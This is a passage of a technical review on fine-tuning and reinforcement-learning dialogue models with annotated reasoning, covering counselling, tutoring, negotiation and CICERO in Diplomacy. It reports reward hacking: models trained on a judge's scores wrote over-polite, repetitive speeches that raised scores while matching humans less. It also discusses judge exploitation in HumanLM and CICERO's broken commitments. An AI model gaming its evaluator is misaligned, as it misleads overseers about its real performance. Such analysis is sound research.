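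On a smaller set of questions, Peng and colleagues also had a strong model reason first and then write its own answers. Models trained on the results scored 45.2 on ArenaHard, slightly better than the 44.0 for models trained on ordinary after-the-fact reasoning. A developer of an assistant could reasonably prefer that method. It is less useful to someone working from transcripts of skilled counsellors, because it discards the counsellors' replies.

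### Rebuilding the reply from a strategy

An earlier remedy checks whether the inferred thought is good enough to reproduce the reply. Xie, Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Dialogue Strategy Learning for Motivational Interviewing via Inductive Reasoning*, applied it to a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. Their procedure runs like this for each of the counsellor's turns:

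1. A language model reads the conversation so far and writes a reply. At first it has no strategy to follow.
2. A second model compares this reply with the counsellor's. If the two are similar, the current strategy stands.
3. If they differ, a third model reads the conversation, the strategy and both replies, and writes a better strategy.
4. The first model tries again with the new strategy. This continues until the replies match or the attempts run out.
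5. A model describes the kind of situation in which the strategy applies.

A typical strategy is to ask open questions when a client hesitates about change. If the model would have produced a turn anyway, that turn gets an empty strategy, which makes sense because there is nothing to teach. However, if the attempts run out, the procedure keeps the last rewrite without testing it.

In terms of Bayes' rule, the loop tests how well a strategy accounts for the reply, but not how likely a counsellor was to have thought of it beforehand. Leaking details of the reply into a strategy would even help it pass. The model that rewrites the strategies is given the counsellor's reply, so if the counsellor asked a client what he would miss about Friday nights at the pub, the model could write "ask what he would miss about Fridays at the pub". That instruction would reproduce the reply at the first attempt.

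Xie and colleagues stored the strategies without fine-tuning a model on them. They looked up those whose situations resembled a new conversation and had a model follow the most suitable one. This reuse protects the method, because a strategy specific to one client, such as an instruction about their Fridays, would not help in a new conversation. Using strategies from only five conversations, GPT-3.5 broke the counselling guidelines in 1.3% of its behaviours, compared with 2.1% for the best of four methods without inferred strategies. Questions and reflections, which are signs of active listening, rose from 54% to 61% of behaviours.

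The models didn't choose as counsellors do, though. A simple reflection repeats what the client said, while a complex one adds meaning to it. The counsellors in the data made 2.3 complex reflections for every simple one. With the inferred strategies, GPT-3.5 made 115 for every simple one and GPT-4 made 135. Xie and colleagues count a higher ratio as better, but a ratio at least 50 times the counsellors' suggests that the models were applying an approved technique almost everywhere, a pattern that checking replies one at a time doesn't reveal.

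Ou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Inductive-Deductive Strategy Reuse for Multi-Turn Instructional Dialogues*, deliberately removed the details of individual messages. They asked GPT-4 for the strategy behind each message that real users had sent to a chatbot, grouped similar strategies, and had GPT-4 write one general strategy for each group, such as asking for specific information to clarify a detail. They then fine-tuned a model to play the user by picking a strategy from a short list and writing a message to match. A strategy that covers many messages is very unlikely to contain the wording of any one of them, but it also can't record what was particular to a turn, which was the advantage of free text over labels.

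### Letting the model annotate its own training data

Ito, Takiguchi and Ariki (2025), in *Enhancing Proactive Dialogue Systems Through Self-Learning of Reasoning and Action-Planning*, used GPT-4o mini both to annotate the data and as the model they fine-tuned. They adapted their fine-tuning method from Proactive Chain-of-Thought, an existing way of prompting a model to analyse the conversation and choose a move before replying. For data, they took 1,000 sellers' turns from the conversations about second-hand goods that He and colleagues had collected.

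GPT-4o mini first labelled each turn with one of ten dialogue acts, such as a counter-offer, and one of fifteen strategies, such as addressing the buyer's concerns. Ito and colleagues then gave it the description of the goods, the seller's target price and the conversation, with both labels and the seller's actual words as hints, and asked it to write the analysis behind those labels and words. Finally, they fine-tuned the same model to produce the analysis, strategy, act and reply from the conversation.

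This method costs little and keeps the reasoning in the learner's own style, but the annotator still sees the reply, so it does more to reduce expense than to prevent leakage. Ito and colleagues did not measure how much of the sellers' wording appeared in the analyses.

| Fine-tuned on | Act (F1) | Strategy (F1) | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies only | – | – | 0.485 |
| Replies and labels | 31.8 | 13.5 | 0.458 |
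| Replies, labels and reasoning | 38.5 | 14.9 | 0.455 |

F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of a model's choices that were right with the share of the right choices it found. Adding the reasoning clearly improved the prediction of acts but barely changed the prediction of strategies. GPT-4o mini also supplied the reference labels for the test, so the scores partly measure how closely a model matches its labelling. A model that had learned to negotiate better could lose points where its choices differed from those labels.

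The trial with people was too small to show whether training on reasoning helped. Four students each bargained once with each version, through machine translation. The sellers trained with reasoning kept 24% of the gap between the buyer's target and the listed price, compared with 23% for those trained on replies alone. The students found the version with reasoning more natural but less coherent and slightly less persuasive.

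### Correction by people

People can also correct what a model has written, as they did for ESCoT's emotional-support conversations. For DemMA, dementia experts checked that the conversations showed the right emotions, speech, actions and memory problems for each illness. (The paper mentions four experts in one place and three in another.) Song and colleagues describe no such check of the reasoning, which they wrote from the finished turns.

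A reviewer of written thoughts has several errors to correct. Some thoughts state the reply and add a reason that plays no part in reaching it. Others rely on facts the speaker didn't have, as when the tutor supposedly knows that the multiplication went wrong. A thought can also be so general that it would suit any reply ("I want to be supportive"), or it can lead to a different reply from the one it should explain. The last error is easy to see when the reply is visible, but the reviewer needs to judge the others before reading the reply, because a reader who knows it will find its justification convincing for the same reason the annotator did.

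Peng and colleagues used that order with judge models. A judge first read only the question and the reasoning, and scored whether the reasoning was sound on its own. In a separate pass, it also read the answer and scored how much the answer seemed to have shaped the reasoning. Human reviewers could follow the same procedure. It would take more work than a single reading, and it may save little effort over having people write the reasoning themselves, given how easily the teachers who worked with Wang and colleagues recorded their own decisions. Reviewers could also correct the reasoning to something a sensible tutor might have thought, but they couldn't confirm that this tutor actually thought it.

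### CICERO and the moves behind a message

In one early project, the annotations were moves in a board game. In Diplomacy, seven players, each in charge of a European power, negotiate in private and then all move at once. Players don't have to keep their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes CICERO, a program from Meta that played the game in ordinary English. The researchers trained its dialogue model on nearly 13 million messages from about 40,000 games between people.

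The researchers labelled each message with its intent, meaning the moves that the sender and recipient would most probably make if nobody wrote anything further. The players' actual moves were a poor substitute, because the sender might have lied or changed plans after a later message. The researchers therefore trained a separate model to predict moves from conversations, using only turns in which the players seemed honest. To label a message, they cut the conversation off at that point, added a line in which the players confirmed their orders, and used the model's prediction.

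On a small test set of hand-labelled messages, these intents matched the content 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method. The match rate rose to 87% when the labelling model was built from one already trained on Diplomacy messages, to 93% with the added agreement, and to 97% after suspected lies were removed.

The labelling model saw the message it was labelling. Bakhtin and colleagues wanted the intent to reveal the message's content, so that the dialogue model would learn to rely on the intent. This was harmless because the dialogue model never had to come up with intents itself. During a game, a separate planning program worked out good moves for CICERO and its partner, and the dialogue model put them into words. DemMA and the fine-tuned negotiator have no such planner, so they must write their own thoughts from the context.

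Giving the model intents improved its messages. Expert players rated messages for 126 situations and found that 93% of the messages agreed with CICERO's plan when the model had both the intent and the state of the board, compared with 83% when it had only the board. The share of notably good messages rose from 29% to 37% when the intent was added. In 40 games in an online league, CICERO scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than once.

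Those results left open whether CICERO won through negotiation or through good moves. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports 24 further games with people, of which CICERO won 20. Players entered their intended moves before negotiating, so that the researchers could see whose minds changed. People adopted 10.9% of the moves CICERO suggested to them, compared with 21.1% of the moves suggested by other people.

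Wongkamjan and colleagues detected a broken commitment in 0.76% of CICERO's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of messages between people, although only about half of the cases their detector flagged were genuine. People still thought 14.4% of CICERO's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. They knew that a program was playing and had become good at recognising it by the end of a game, which may explain some of the distrust.

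In another 180 games, copies of CICERO played only each other, and some of them could send messages. The most useful kind of messaging gained a copy about 0.2 supply centres (the territories that decide the game), and the true effect could easily have been zero. Playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres. So CICERO's strength came mainly from its planner. The intents helped it describe its moves accurately but didn't make it persuasive. An intent records which moves a player has in mind, but not why the other player should agree to them. Bakhtin and colleagues had already noted that such intents gave CICERO little control over asking questions or explaining its actions.

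## How thoughts enter the training objective

A model that must generate its own thoughts, unlike CICERO's dialogue model, needs a training objective that covers both its thoughts and its replies.

### Thought first, then reply

The most common method treats the thought as the opening part of the answer. Each training example contains a context x, a thought z and a reply y. The model learns to write z and then y as one continuous text, and training maximises the log-probability of that text:

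log p(z, y | x) = log p(z | x) + log p(y | x, z)

The first term measures how well the model predicts the thought from the conversation, and the second measures how well it predicts the reply from the conversation and the thought. *Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes the same quantity as a sum over tokens, each predicted from everything before it. Plain fine-tuning works the same way, so adding thoughts requires changing only the data.

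This objective can distinguish between explanations that have the same loss under plain fine-tuning. In the earlier example, the tutor's question about 6 times 9 had the same loss whether the tutors who asked it were looking for the slip or hinting at the order of operations. Suppose the annotation is that the tutor was looking for the slip. Under the first explanation, 60% of tutors had that thought and half of those used these words, so the loss is 0.51 on the thought and 0.69 on the reply, or 1.20 in total. Under the second, no tutor looking for the slip would use these words, so the loss is infinite.

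The reply term always conditions on the annotated thought. At run time the model continues from a thought it has written itself, and if that thought is poor, the model has still been trained to write a reply that fits it.

### Most of the loss falls on the thought

Every token counts once in the sum, so the longer part has more weight. In *ESCoT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a set of 1,708 emotional-support conversations, each with reasoning attached to one reply, and fine-tuned the open model Llama 2 on 1,195 of them. ChatGPT wrote the reasoning from the conversation and the name of the supporter's strategy, and people then corrected it. The average lengths across the whole set were as follows.

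| Part | Average length | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| The seeker's emotion | 7.9 | 5% |
| What triggered it | 17.6 | 12% |
| How the seeker sees the situation | 36.1 | 24% |
| Why the supporter chose this strategy | 60.5 | 41% |
| The reply | 26.6 | 18% |

The four parts of the reasoning add up to 122.1 out of 148.7. If every token contributed equally, about 82% of the loss would fall on the reasoning. The true share is probably a little lower, because the annotations follow a template in which, for example, the emotion always starts with "The seeker feels", and a model soon predicts such phrases almost perfectly. If the average reasoning token contributed half as much loss as the average reply token, the share would be 70%. In MIRI's planned runs, thoughts similarly made up about 250 of every 300 words. A strategy label takes up far less. Supporters' turns in ESConv average 21 on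 the same scale, so a two-word label would be about 9% of the text.

A developer who watches the total loss on such data is therefore mostly watching how well the model imitates the annotator's explanations, and the loss could fall for some time without any improvement in the replies. Weights can correct the balance:

L = − w_z · log p(z | x) − w_y · log p(y | x, z)

With the lengths above, setting w_z to 0.22 times w_y would give the two parts equal total weight in the loss. DemMA's loss has weights of this kind. Equal weight isn't obviously best, though. If the thought determines the reply, a model that writes poor thoughts will also reply poorly, however well it has learned to follow them.

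### Other arrangements

Developers can also divide the two terms between models, reverse their order or leave one of them out.

| Arrangement | What training teaches | Can the thought affect the reply at run time? |
|---|---|---|
| One model, thought first | To write the thought, then a reply that follows from it | Yes |
| Separate planner and writer | The same, with one model for each step | Yes |
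| One model, reply first | To write the reply, then a thought that explains it | No |
| Loss on the reply only | To use a thought that is already there | Yes, if something else supplies the thought |
| Loss on the thought only | To write the thought | Yes, but training hasn't taught the model to use it |
| Thoughts dropped at run time | To write both, though users get a reply written without a thought | No |

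*DecoupledESC* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) splits emotional support between a planner, which predicts the strategy from the conversation, and a writer, which produces the reply from the conversation and the strategy. Their losses are the two terms of the joint objective, but each trains a separate network, so a long thought can't outweigh the reply in training.

Their main argument for the split concerns a later stage, preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers to the same context. An answer that combines a good strategy with a clumsy reply is hard to use as the worse answer. If the better answer has a different strategy, training discourages a suitable one. If both answers have the same strategy, its probability cancels out of the comparison and the model learns nothing about choosing a strategy. In a test, pairs whose worse answer had both a bad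 strategy and a bad reply did more to correct a model's overuse of certain strategies than pairs whose worse answer had only a bad reply. The argument doesn't apply to ordinary fine-tuning, where the joint objective already separates into two terms. A split also has a drawback, because the writer is trained on correct strategies but has to work from the planner's mistaken ones at run time.

Some turns use several strategies. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* describes a single model that writes each strategy immediately before the part of the reply that uses it, so its choice of a second strategy can depend on what it has just written.

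Placing the thought z after the reply y changes the objective to log p(y | x) + log p(z | x, y). The total is still the log-probability of the thought and reply together, but the first term is now exactly the plain fine-tuning objective. Training on the thought can affect the reply only indirectly, by changing the network that writes both. This order is therefore a good control. Comparing it with the thought-first order, using the same words, shows how much of a benefit depends on the thought coming before the reply.

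When training ignores the loss on the thought, the model learns to use thoughts without learning to write them. CICERO's dialogue model was trained this way. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) first did the same so that models would get used to answering after a thought, then trained the thoughts.

Dropping the thoughts at run time makes replies faster and cheaper. But the joint objective never trains the model to reply without a thought, so a developer who plans to drop them should include some examples without thoughts in the training data. Any remaining benefit from training on thoughts must come from changes to the shared network, as with the reversed order.

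### A lower bound on the reply's probability

Training on thoughts also trains the reply by raising a lower bound on its probability, because the probability of a thought and a reply together can't be greater than the probability of the reply alone. The following derivation shows how tight this bound is. Let q(z | x, y) be the probability that an annotator who has seen the conversation and the reply writes thought z.

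1. The reply's probability is a sum over thoughts: log p(y | x) = log Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z).
2. Multiplying and dividing each term by q changes nothing: log p(y | x) = log Σ q(z | x, y) · [p(z | x) · p(y | x, z) / q(z | x, y)]. The sum is now an average of the bracket over the annotator's thoughts.
3. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so log p(y | x) ≥ Σ q(z | x, y) · log [p(z | x) · p(y | x, z) / q(z | x, y)].
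4. The logarithm of the bracket splits into three parts, which gives the bound:

log p(y | x) ≥ E_q[log p(z | x) + log p(y | x, z)] + H(q)

E_q averages the joint objective over the thoughts the annotator might write. The last term, H(q), is the entropy of those thoughts, which measures how varied they are. It depends only on the annotator, so it is constant once the annotations are fixed, and anything that raises the joint objective raises the bound by the same amount. *PromptCoT 2.0* (2025), which describes a way of generating practice problems for language models, uses the same step. A data set with one thought per turn estimates the average from a single sample.

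The gap between the two sides depends on how the annotator chooses thoughts. Suppose only two thoughts could lead to a reply. The model gives the first a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.3, and it gives the reply a probability of 0.4 after the first and 0.2 after the second. The reply's total probability is 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30, and its logarithm is −1.20. If the annotator always writes the first thought, the bound is −1.43, and if the annotator always writes the second, it is −2.81. An annotator who writes the first 80% of the time and the second 20% closes the gap, because those are the probabilities of the two thoughts given the reply, by Bayes' rule.

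With that ideal annotator, fine-tuning on thoughts and replies changes the network in exactly the direction that makes the reply more probable, averaged over all the thoughts the model might have. Hoffman, Phan and colleagues based a training method on this fact in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023). They stored one thought for each question and repeatedly changed it at random, in a way that moved the stored thoughts closer to the Bayesian ideal.

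Which thoughts are ideal depends on the model's own probabilities, so it changes as the model learns. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) therefore describes a repeated cycle of sampling thoughts that fit the current model and the known answer, then fine-tuning on the thoughts and answers together. Fine-tuning on a finished set of annotations is equivalent to doing the second step once.

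The bound matters only when somebody has to guess the thoughts. If the speakers had recorded exactly what they were thinking, the joint objective would be the likelihood of the complete data.

### The annotator sees the reply and the model doesn't

Rearranging the same bound shows what the annotator's extra knowledge costs:

log p(y | x) ≥ E_q[log p(y | x, z)] − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z | x))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when the two are equal. The first term rewards thoughts that make the reply easy to predict. The second penalizes thoughts that the model wouldn't write from the conversation alone. A thought that reveals the reply improves the first term but also increases the penalty.

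Training can reduce the penalty but often can't remove it. Suppose half of tutors respond to the answer 99 by asking about the multiplication and half by asking about the addition, and the annotator always blames the step the tutor asked about. The earlier conversation doesn't indicate which step that will be, so the best prediction gives each diagnosis a probability of one half. The penalty then stays at log 2, or about 0.69, however long training lasts. At run time, the model samples one of the two diagnoses and generates the matching question.

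Even so, this model asks the two questions as often as the tutors did. In general, a model that fitted the annotated data perfectly would produce each reply as often as it appears in the transcripts, whatever thoughts the annotator wrote, and so would a perfect model trained on the transcripts alone. The objective alone therefore gives no reason to expect better replies from annotated data. Any advantage must come from the limits of real data and the imperfections of real models. According to *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, thoughts should help when predicting the thought from the question and predicting the answer from the thought are both easier than predicting the answer directly from the question. A tutor's judgement that a pupil is guessing could meet this condition, because the pupil's earlier answers give evidence for it and it rules out many replies. The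 diagnoses in the example don't meet it, because predicting the diagnosis is as hard as predicting the tutor's question.

A developer can also train the annotator. In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, the annotating model receives the correct answer as a hint and learns to favour thoughts that make a correct answer more likely. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) points out that a better annotator doesn't guarantee a better model. A penalty discourages the annotator from writing thoughts the model would rarely write, but it doesn't make the annotator cover all the thoughts the model would often write. Some of those may never appear in training, and the model will still produce them when it isn't given the answer.

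### Rewarding thoughts that predict the real reply

Gandhi and colleagues avoided the mismatch by having the model write its thoughts from the conversation alone, in training as well as at run time. In the notation of the bound, q is then the same as p(z | x), the penalty is zero, and this remains:

log p(y | x) ≥ E[log p(y | x, z)], averaged over thoughts z that the model writes from x

The data are ordinary transcripts without annotated thoughts. But the model writes its thoughts without seeing the reply, so many of them will have little to do with it, and the model has to try a lot of them.

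Training follows the gradient of the right-hand side, which is the direction of change in the network that raises it fastest. Changing the network affects both the reply's probability after each thought and the probability of writing that thought, so the gradient has two terms:

E[∇ log p(y | x, z)] + E[(log p(y | x, z) − b) · ∇ log p(z | x)]

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the human's reply, with the model's own thought placed before it. The second is reinforcement learning, which here means that the model tries out different thoughts and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A thought's score is the log-probability of the human's reply after that thought. The model writes 16 thoughts at a time for the same conversation, and the baseline b is their average score. If the reply has a log-probability of −10 after one thought and −14 after another, and the average is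 −12, training makes the first thought more likely and the second less likely.

Gandhi and colleagues compared this method with plain fine-tuning and with two versions of a judge reward, all starting from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open 3-billion-parameter model. The judge, another copy of that model, scored each generated line on how close it came in meaning to the human's line and how much of that line's information it contained. The win rates compare generated lines with the human's real line.

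| Training | Mean log-probability of the human's reply | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Plain fine-tuning | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Judge reward, without thoughts | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge reward, with thoughts | −10.2 | 0% |
| Log-probability reward, with thoughts | −1.24 | 49.75% |

Using the judge's scores as the reward did more harm when the model had thoughts. Thoughts seem to help a model get better at whatever its training rewards. The judge's scores rose to about 1.8 out of 2 for the model with thoughts and 1.4 for the model without, while the models gave the human replies less and less probability. The models had learned to write long, over-polite speeches, repeat recent turns and offer several alternative lines in brackets.

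The gain in log-probability from −1.72 to −1.24 is the stronger evidence that thoughts help. If the figures are per token, as Gandhi and colleagues' description of the measure as perplexity suggests, the gain makes each token of the human's words about 1.6 times as probable on average. The comparison may slightly understate the thinking model's result. Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that scoring a reply after one sampled thought gives, on average, a lower figure than its true log-probability over all thoughts, and a model without thoughts is not affected. However, the thinking model's training curve starts at about −2.4, well above the untrained model's −3.56, so something other than the reward already differed between the conditions. Perhaps it was the prompt, which Gandhi and colleagues say they refined with substantial effect.

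The 2.5-point difference in win rates is well within sampling error. Two people judged 100 lines from each model and could call a tie. If the items are independent and the win rate is near 50%, the standard error of each rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. The standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 14. Even if the two people's verdicts counted as 200 independent judgements, the margin would be about 10 points. Ties reduce these figures a little, but a reliable test of a gap this small would need roughly 3,000 items for each model. Even the 10.75-point gain from plain fine-tuning is only about one and a half standard errors over 100 items. People clearly rejected the judge-trained models, but the study is too small to show whether they preferred replies that followed a thought.

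Kwiatkowski and colleagues found a further reason for caution when they used the same reward and two-term gradient on two 3-billion-parameter models. Thoughts helped substantially on mathematics problems with short answers. One model got 43% of a standard set right, compared with 14% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. The benefit disappeared when the answers were long. The next table gives results for general requests to an assistant, where the reference answers are mostly long.

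| Model | Log-probability after plain fine-tuning | Log-probability with rewarded thoughts | Length of thoughts before and after training, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | −0.938 | −0.940 | 134 → 14 |
| Qwen2.5 | −0.891 | −0.890 | 84 → 17 |

The lengths include the markers around the thought, so hardly any thinking was left. The reward had taught the models to stop thinking, and they ended up like models trained with plain fine-tuning. Before training, longer thoughts tended to go with a lower probability for the right answer, so the reward initially favoured short ones. When the researchers penalised short thoughts, the thoughts stayed long but the results got worse. Training the models beforehand on examples with thoughts, with the loss on the answer only, also kept the length stable but did no better than plain fine-tuning. The researchers note that an earlier study, which trained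 for about ten times as long with a related reward, eventually outperformed plain fine-tuning on long answers.

Replies in everyday dialogue are short, so they may behave more like the short answers. Gandhi and colleagues don't report how long their model's thoughts were after training, but a model that had stopped producing them should have ended up close to the −1.72 of plain fine-tuning.

The form of the reward also matters. Wang, Liu and colleagues show that rewarding the average probability of the reply's tokens, a natural choice, can favour empty thoughts. Most tokens are easy to predict once a sentence is under way, so a thought that helps with the few hard ones raises the average only slightly. Their method gives more weight to tokens that the model predicts poorly without a thought, and rewards a thought only if it does better than no thought. In a tutor's reply, the hard tokens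 would often be the first few, which determine whether the tutor asks, hints or explains. Gandhi and colleagues also tried comparing each thought with no thought, but found that comparing thoughts with one another worked better.

### Scoring the thought itself

A judge model can also score the content of a thought. In *HumanLM*, Wu and colleagues trained a model to describe the person it was imitating along six dimensions: belief, goal, emotion, value, stance and communication style. For each batch of training examples, they picked one dimension, had the model write several descriptions, and had the judge compare them with what the real person wrote. The model also received a reward for its final response.

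They score the parts separately because a single score for a response is ambiguous. A response with the right stance and the wrong emotion can earn the same score as one with the right emotion and the wrong stance, so the model can't learn from the score which part to change.

The study compared several of the objectives above on the same model, again scoring responses out of 100 for how well they matched the real person's key points.

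| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5 |
| Fine-tuning on responses only | 6.5 |
| Fine-tuning on thoughts written by GPT-5 mini, then responses | 8.6 |
| Reward for the response, without thoughts | 10.3 |
| Reward for the response, with thoughts | 10.4 |
| Reward for the response and the content of the thoughts | 13.2 |

Adding annotated thoughts recovered about two thirds of the performance lost to plain fine-tuning but didn't improve on the untrained model. Letting the model think made almost no difference when the reward covered only the response. Performance improved when the reward also covered the model's thoughts about the person.

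Since a judge model gave these rewards, the models could have learned to exploit it, as happened in the experiment by Gandhi and colleagues. Two checks suggest that this wasn't the main cause of the improvement. Wu and colleagues used different judge models for training and testing. They also asked 111 people to write their own response and compare it with three generated ones. The response from the model with scored thoughts was closest for 41% of participants, compared with 28% for the model rewarded only for its responses and 31% for the untrained model.

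### Rewarding the outcome of a conversation

All the rewards so far depend on what a person really said, so they treat a counsellor's mediocre replies as targets along with the good ones. Reinforcement learning on outcomes needs no human replies. The model holds a conversation, something scores the result, and training makes the thoughts and replies that led to high scores more likely:

E[(R − b) · ∇(log p(z | x) + log p(y | x, z))]

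R is the score and b is again a baseline. In a longer conversation, the thoughts and replies of every turn contribute to the sum. The model now writes the reply y itself, and the thought and the reply receive the same credit. If a poor thought comes before a good reply, training reinforces both.

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to comfort people. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, simulated a person with a personality, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. After each reply, the simulation updated a score for the person's mood from 0 to 100, and the reward was the final score divided by 100. One version of the model had to write a thought before each reply and received no reward if it left out the markers around the thought, but the content of the thought was not scored.

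The researchers trained each version with two standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO. With PPO, they also tried a simulated user who was more reserved and harder to please. The scores are average final moods in test conversations with the ordinary simulated user. The untrained model scored 13.3.

| Algorithm and simulated user in training | Without thoughts | With thoughts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
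| PPO, ordinary user | 61.7 | 79.2 | 17.5 |
| GRPO, ordinary user | 68.3 | 72.0 | 3.7 |
| PPO, demanding user | 19.8 | 66.4 | 46.6 |

The models with thoughts did better each time, but the size of the benefit varied greatly. Part of the benefit seems to be more stable training, since the version without thoughts collapsed under PPO, while the gap was small under the steadier GRPO. The demanding user accepted only 33% of the strategies models tried, compared with 52% for the ordinary user. A model that started out weak would therefore rarely have found a strategy that earned a reward, and thinking may have helped it find one.

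Any improvement is hard to attribute to the thoughts themselves, because the prompts for the two versions also differed in other ways. The prompt for the version with thoughts included an instruction to consider emotionally intelligent strategies before replying. The other prompt didn't mention strategies and called for brief, casual replies with interjections and everyday phrases. A distressed person might well respond better to a longer, more considered reply, whether or not a thought came first. The comparison needed a third version, with the advice about strategies but without the thoughts. DeepSeek-V3 also simulated the user in both training and testing, so the scores may partly reflect how well the replies suited that simulated user.

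Rewards can also target a particular kind of turn. Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to ask clarifying questions when a user's travel or restaurant booking was ambiguous. The model wrote a thought and then a question, and was rewarded for correct format and for the question's quality, as rated by a judge model. It completed 46% of test bookings, compared with 29% after fine-tuning on example conversations and 26% before training, although the reward didn't depend on completing them. Its thoughts grew longer during training without any reward for length, the opposite of what Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw. Early in training, the model tended to conclude that the conversation already contained everything necessary, but later it considered what was missing. Preference training on pairs of conversations with and without the clarifying question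 also reached 46%, so the gain didn't depend on reinforcement learning.

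## What reasoning annotations change in dialogue models

To test directly what reasoning annotations add, researchers run an ablation in which they train copies of one model on the same conversations, with and without the reasoning, and compare them. Most of these experiments concern emotional support, where ESConv provides a shared set of labelled conversations.

### ESCoT, an early ablation

In ESCoT's chains, four parts of reasoning come before the reply. In one conversation, a support seeker who keeps procrastinating admits to feeling not good enough for the work, and the supporter asks them to imagine finishing a task early. The reasoning before that reply might be that the seeker feels discouraged (the emotion), that unfinished tasks set this off (the trigger), that the seeker thinks they lack the ability (the seeker's view), and that the supporter can use imagery to ease the self-doubt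 (the reason for the strategy).

Zhang and colleagues used ChatGPT, rather than real seekers and supporters, to produce these conversations. They had it generate 2,943 situations modelled on those in ESConv and write a conversation for each, using ESConv's strategies and six more from a book on counselling skills. The annotated conversations come from this collection, so ChatGPT also wrote the replies used as the standard in the ablation.

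They fine-tuned Llama 2 on four versions of the chain, with ten passes through the data for each. Three annotators rated a random sample of 50 replies from 0 to 2. For the last column of the table, two annotators read 100 chains and judged whether the reply used the intended strategy, and a third settled their disagreements.

| Parts the model learned to write | Word overlap (BLEU-1) | Coherence | Informativeness | Empathy | Reply matches strategy |
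|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | 17.45 | 1.63 | 1.32 | 1.42 | – |
| Strategy reason, reply | 16.36 | 1.44 | 1.19 | 1.40 | 64% |
| Emotion, strategy reason, reply | 16.03 | 1.63 | 1.36 | 1.66 | 79% |
| All five parts | 15.59 | 1.65 | 1.51 | 1.71 | 85% |

Human raters scored the full chain highest, but its replies overlapped least with the reference replies. Less expectedly, the model in the second row, which only explained its strategy before replying, got lower ratings than a model that didn't reason at all, although the strategy reason is the longest part of the chain. Most of the gain in empathy came with the emotion, the shortest part. This might reflect a real change in what the model attends to, or only a change in wording. A model that has just written that the seeker feels overwhelmed will probably use the word again in its reply, and raters may count that as empathy.

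The ratings can't support much detail of this kind. Agreement between raters was 0.27 to 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.6 points and each version had 50 replies, the standard error of a difference would be 0.12. The gain in empathy over the reply-only model (0.29) would then be about 2.4 standard errors, the gain in informativeness (0.19) about 1.6, and the gain in coherence close to zero. The 85% and 64% figures compare long reasoning with short reasoning, because a model that states no strategy can't depart from one.

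### What word overlap rewards

BLEU-1 is the percentage of words in a model's reply that also occur in the reference reply, with a penalty for replies that are too short. Related measures count matching word pairs or measure the longest sequence of words the two replies share. All of them treat one recorded reply as the right answer.

Take the pupil who answered 99 to 6 times 9 + 2, and suppose the tutor's recorded reply was "Let's look at this together. What is 6 times 9?" Here are two replies a model might give:

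- "Let's look at this together. What is 9 plus 2?" Eight of its ten words are in the tutor's reply, so it scores 80. It also invites the pupil to add before multiplying, which is wrong.
- "Could you do just the multiplication for me?" It makes the tutor's move and scores 0.

Word overlap measures imitation of wording more directly than it measures strategy. It also favours plain fine-tuning, which trains a model to produce the words the metric counts. Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason for the reply-only model's lead on overlap, and for their decision to use human raters.

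A fall in overlap isn't evidence of better replies either, since replies unrelated to what the seeker said would also score badly. A rise is also ambiguous, because more words will match whether a thought leads the model to make the same move as the human or the model has simply learned the supporters' stock phrases more thoroughly.

### Later ablations on single replies

Later projects repeated the comparison with more data. In *CARE*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to annotate ESConv with four-part reasoning chains covering the seeker's situation, beliefs, emotions, and a plan for support. They dropped every chain whose plan disagreed with the strategy label in the data, which left 8,186 turns for fine-tuning Llama 3.1, an open 8-billion-parameter model. They used the other 4,573 turns for a second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model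 only when it wrote all four parts in order and chose the labelled strategy. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*, from the same group, uses the same kind of chain.

*SocialSim* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4 write 3,229 new support conversations, reasoning about the seeker before each of the supporter's replies rather than adding a rationale afterwards. *STRIDE-ED* (Ji, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used EmpatheticDialogues, a large collection of conversations in which one person describes an emotional experience and another responds. The reasoning chain in *STRIDE-ED* summarises the situation, names the emotion, and chooses a strategy and the actions that carry it out.

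The table gives BLEU-1 after fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning on the reasoning.

| Study | Test conversations | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Their own | 17.45 | 15.59 |
| Zhu and colleagues | ESConv | 13.55 | 14.93 |
| Chen and colleagues | Their own | 31.44 | 32.19 |
| Chen and colleagues | ESConv | 21.47 | 21.73 |
| Ji and colleagues | EmpatheticDialogues | 22.55 | 23.52 |
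| *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* | ESConv | 17.04 | 18.05 |

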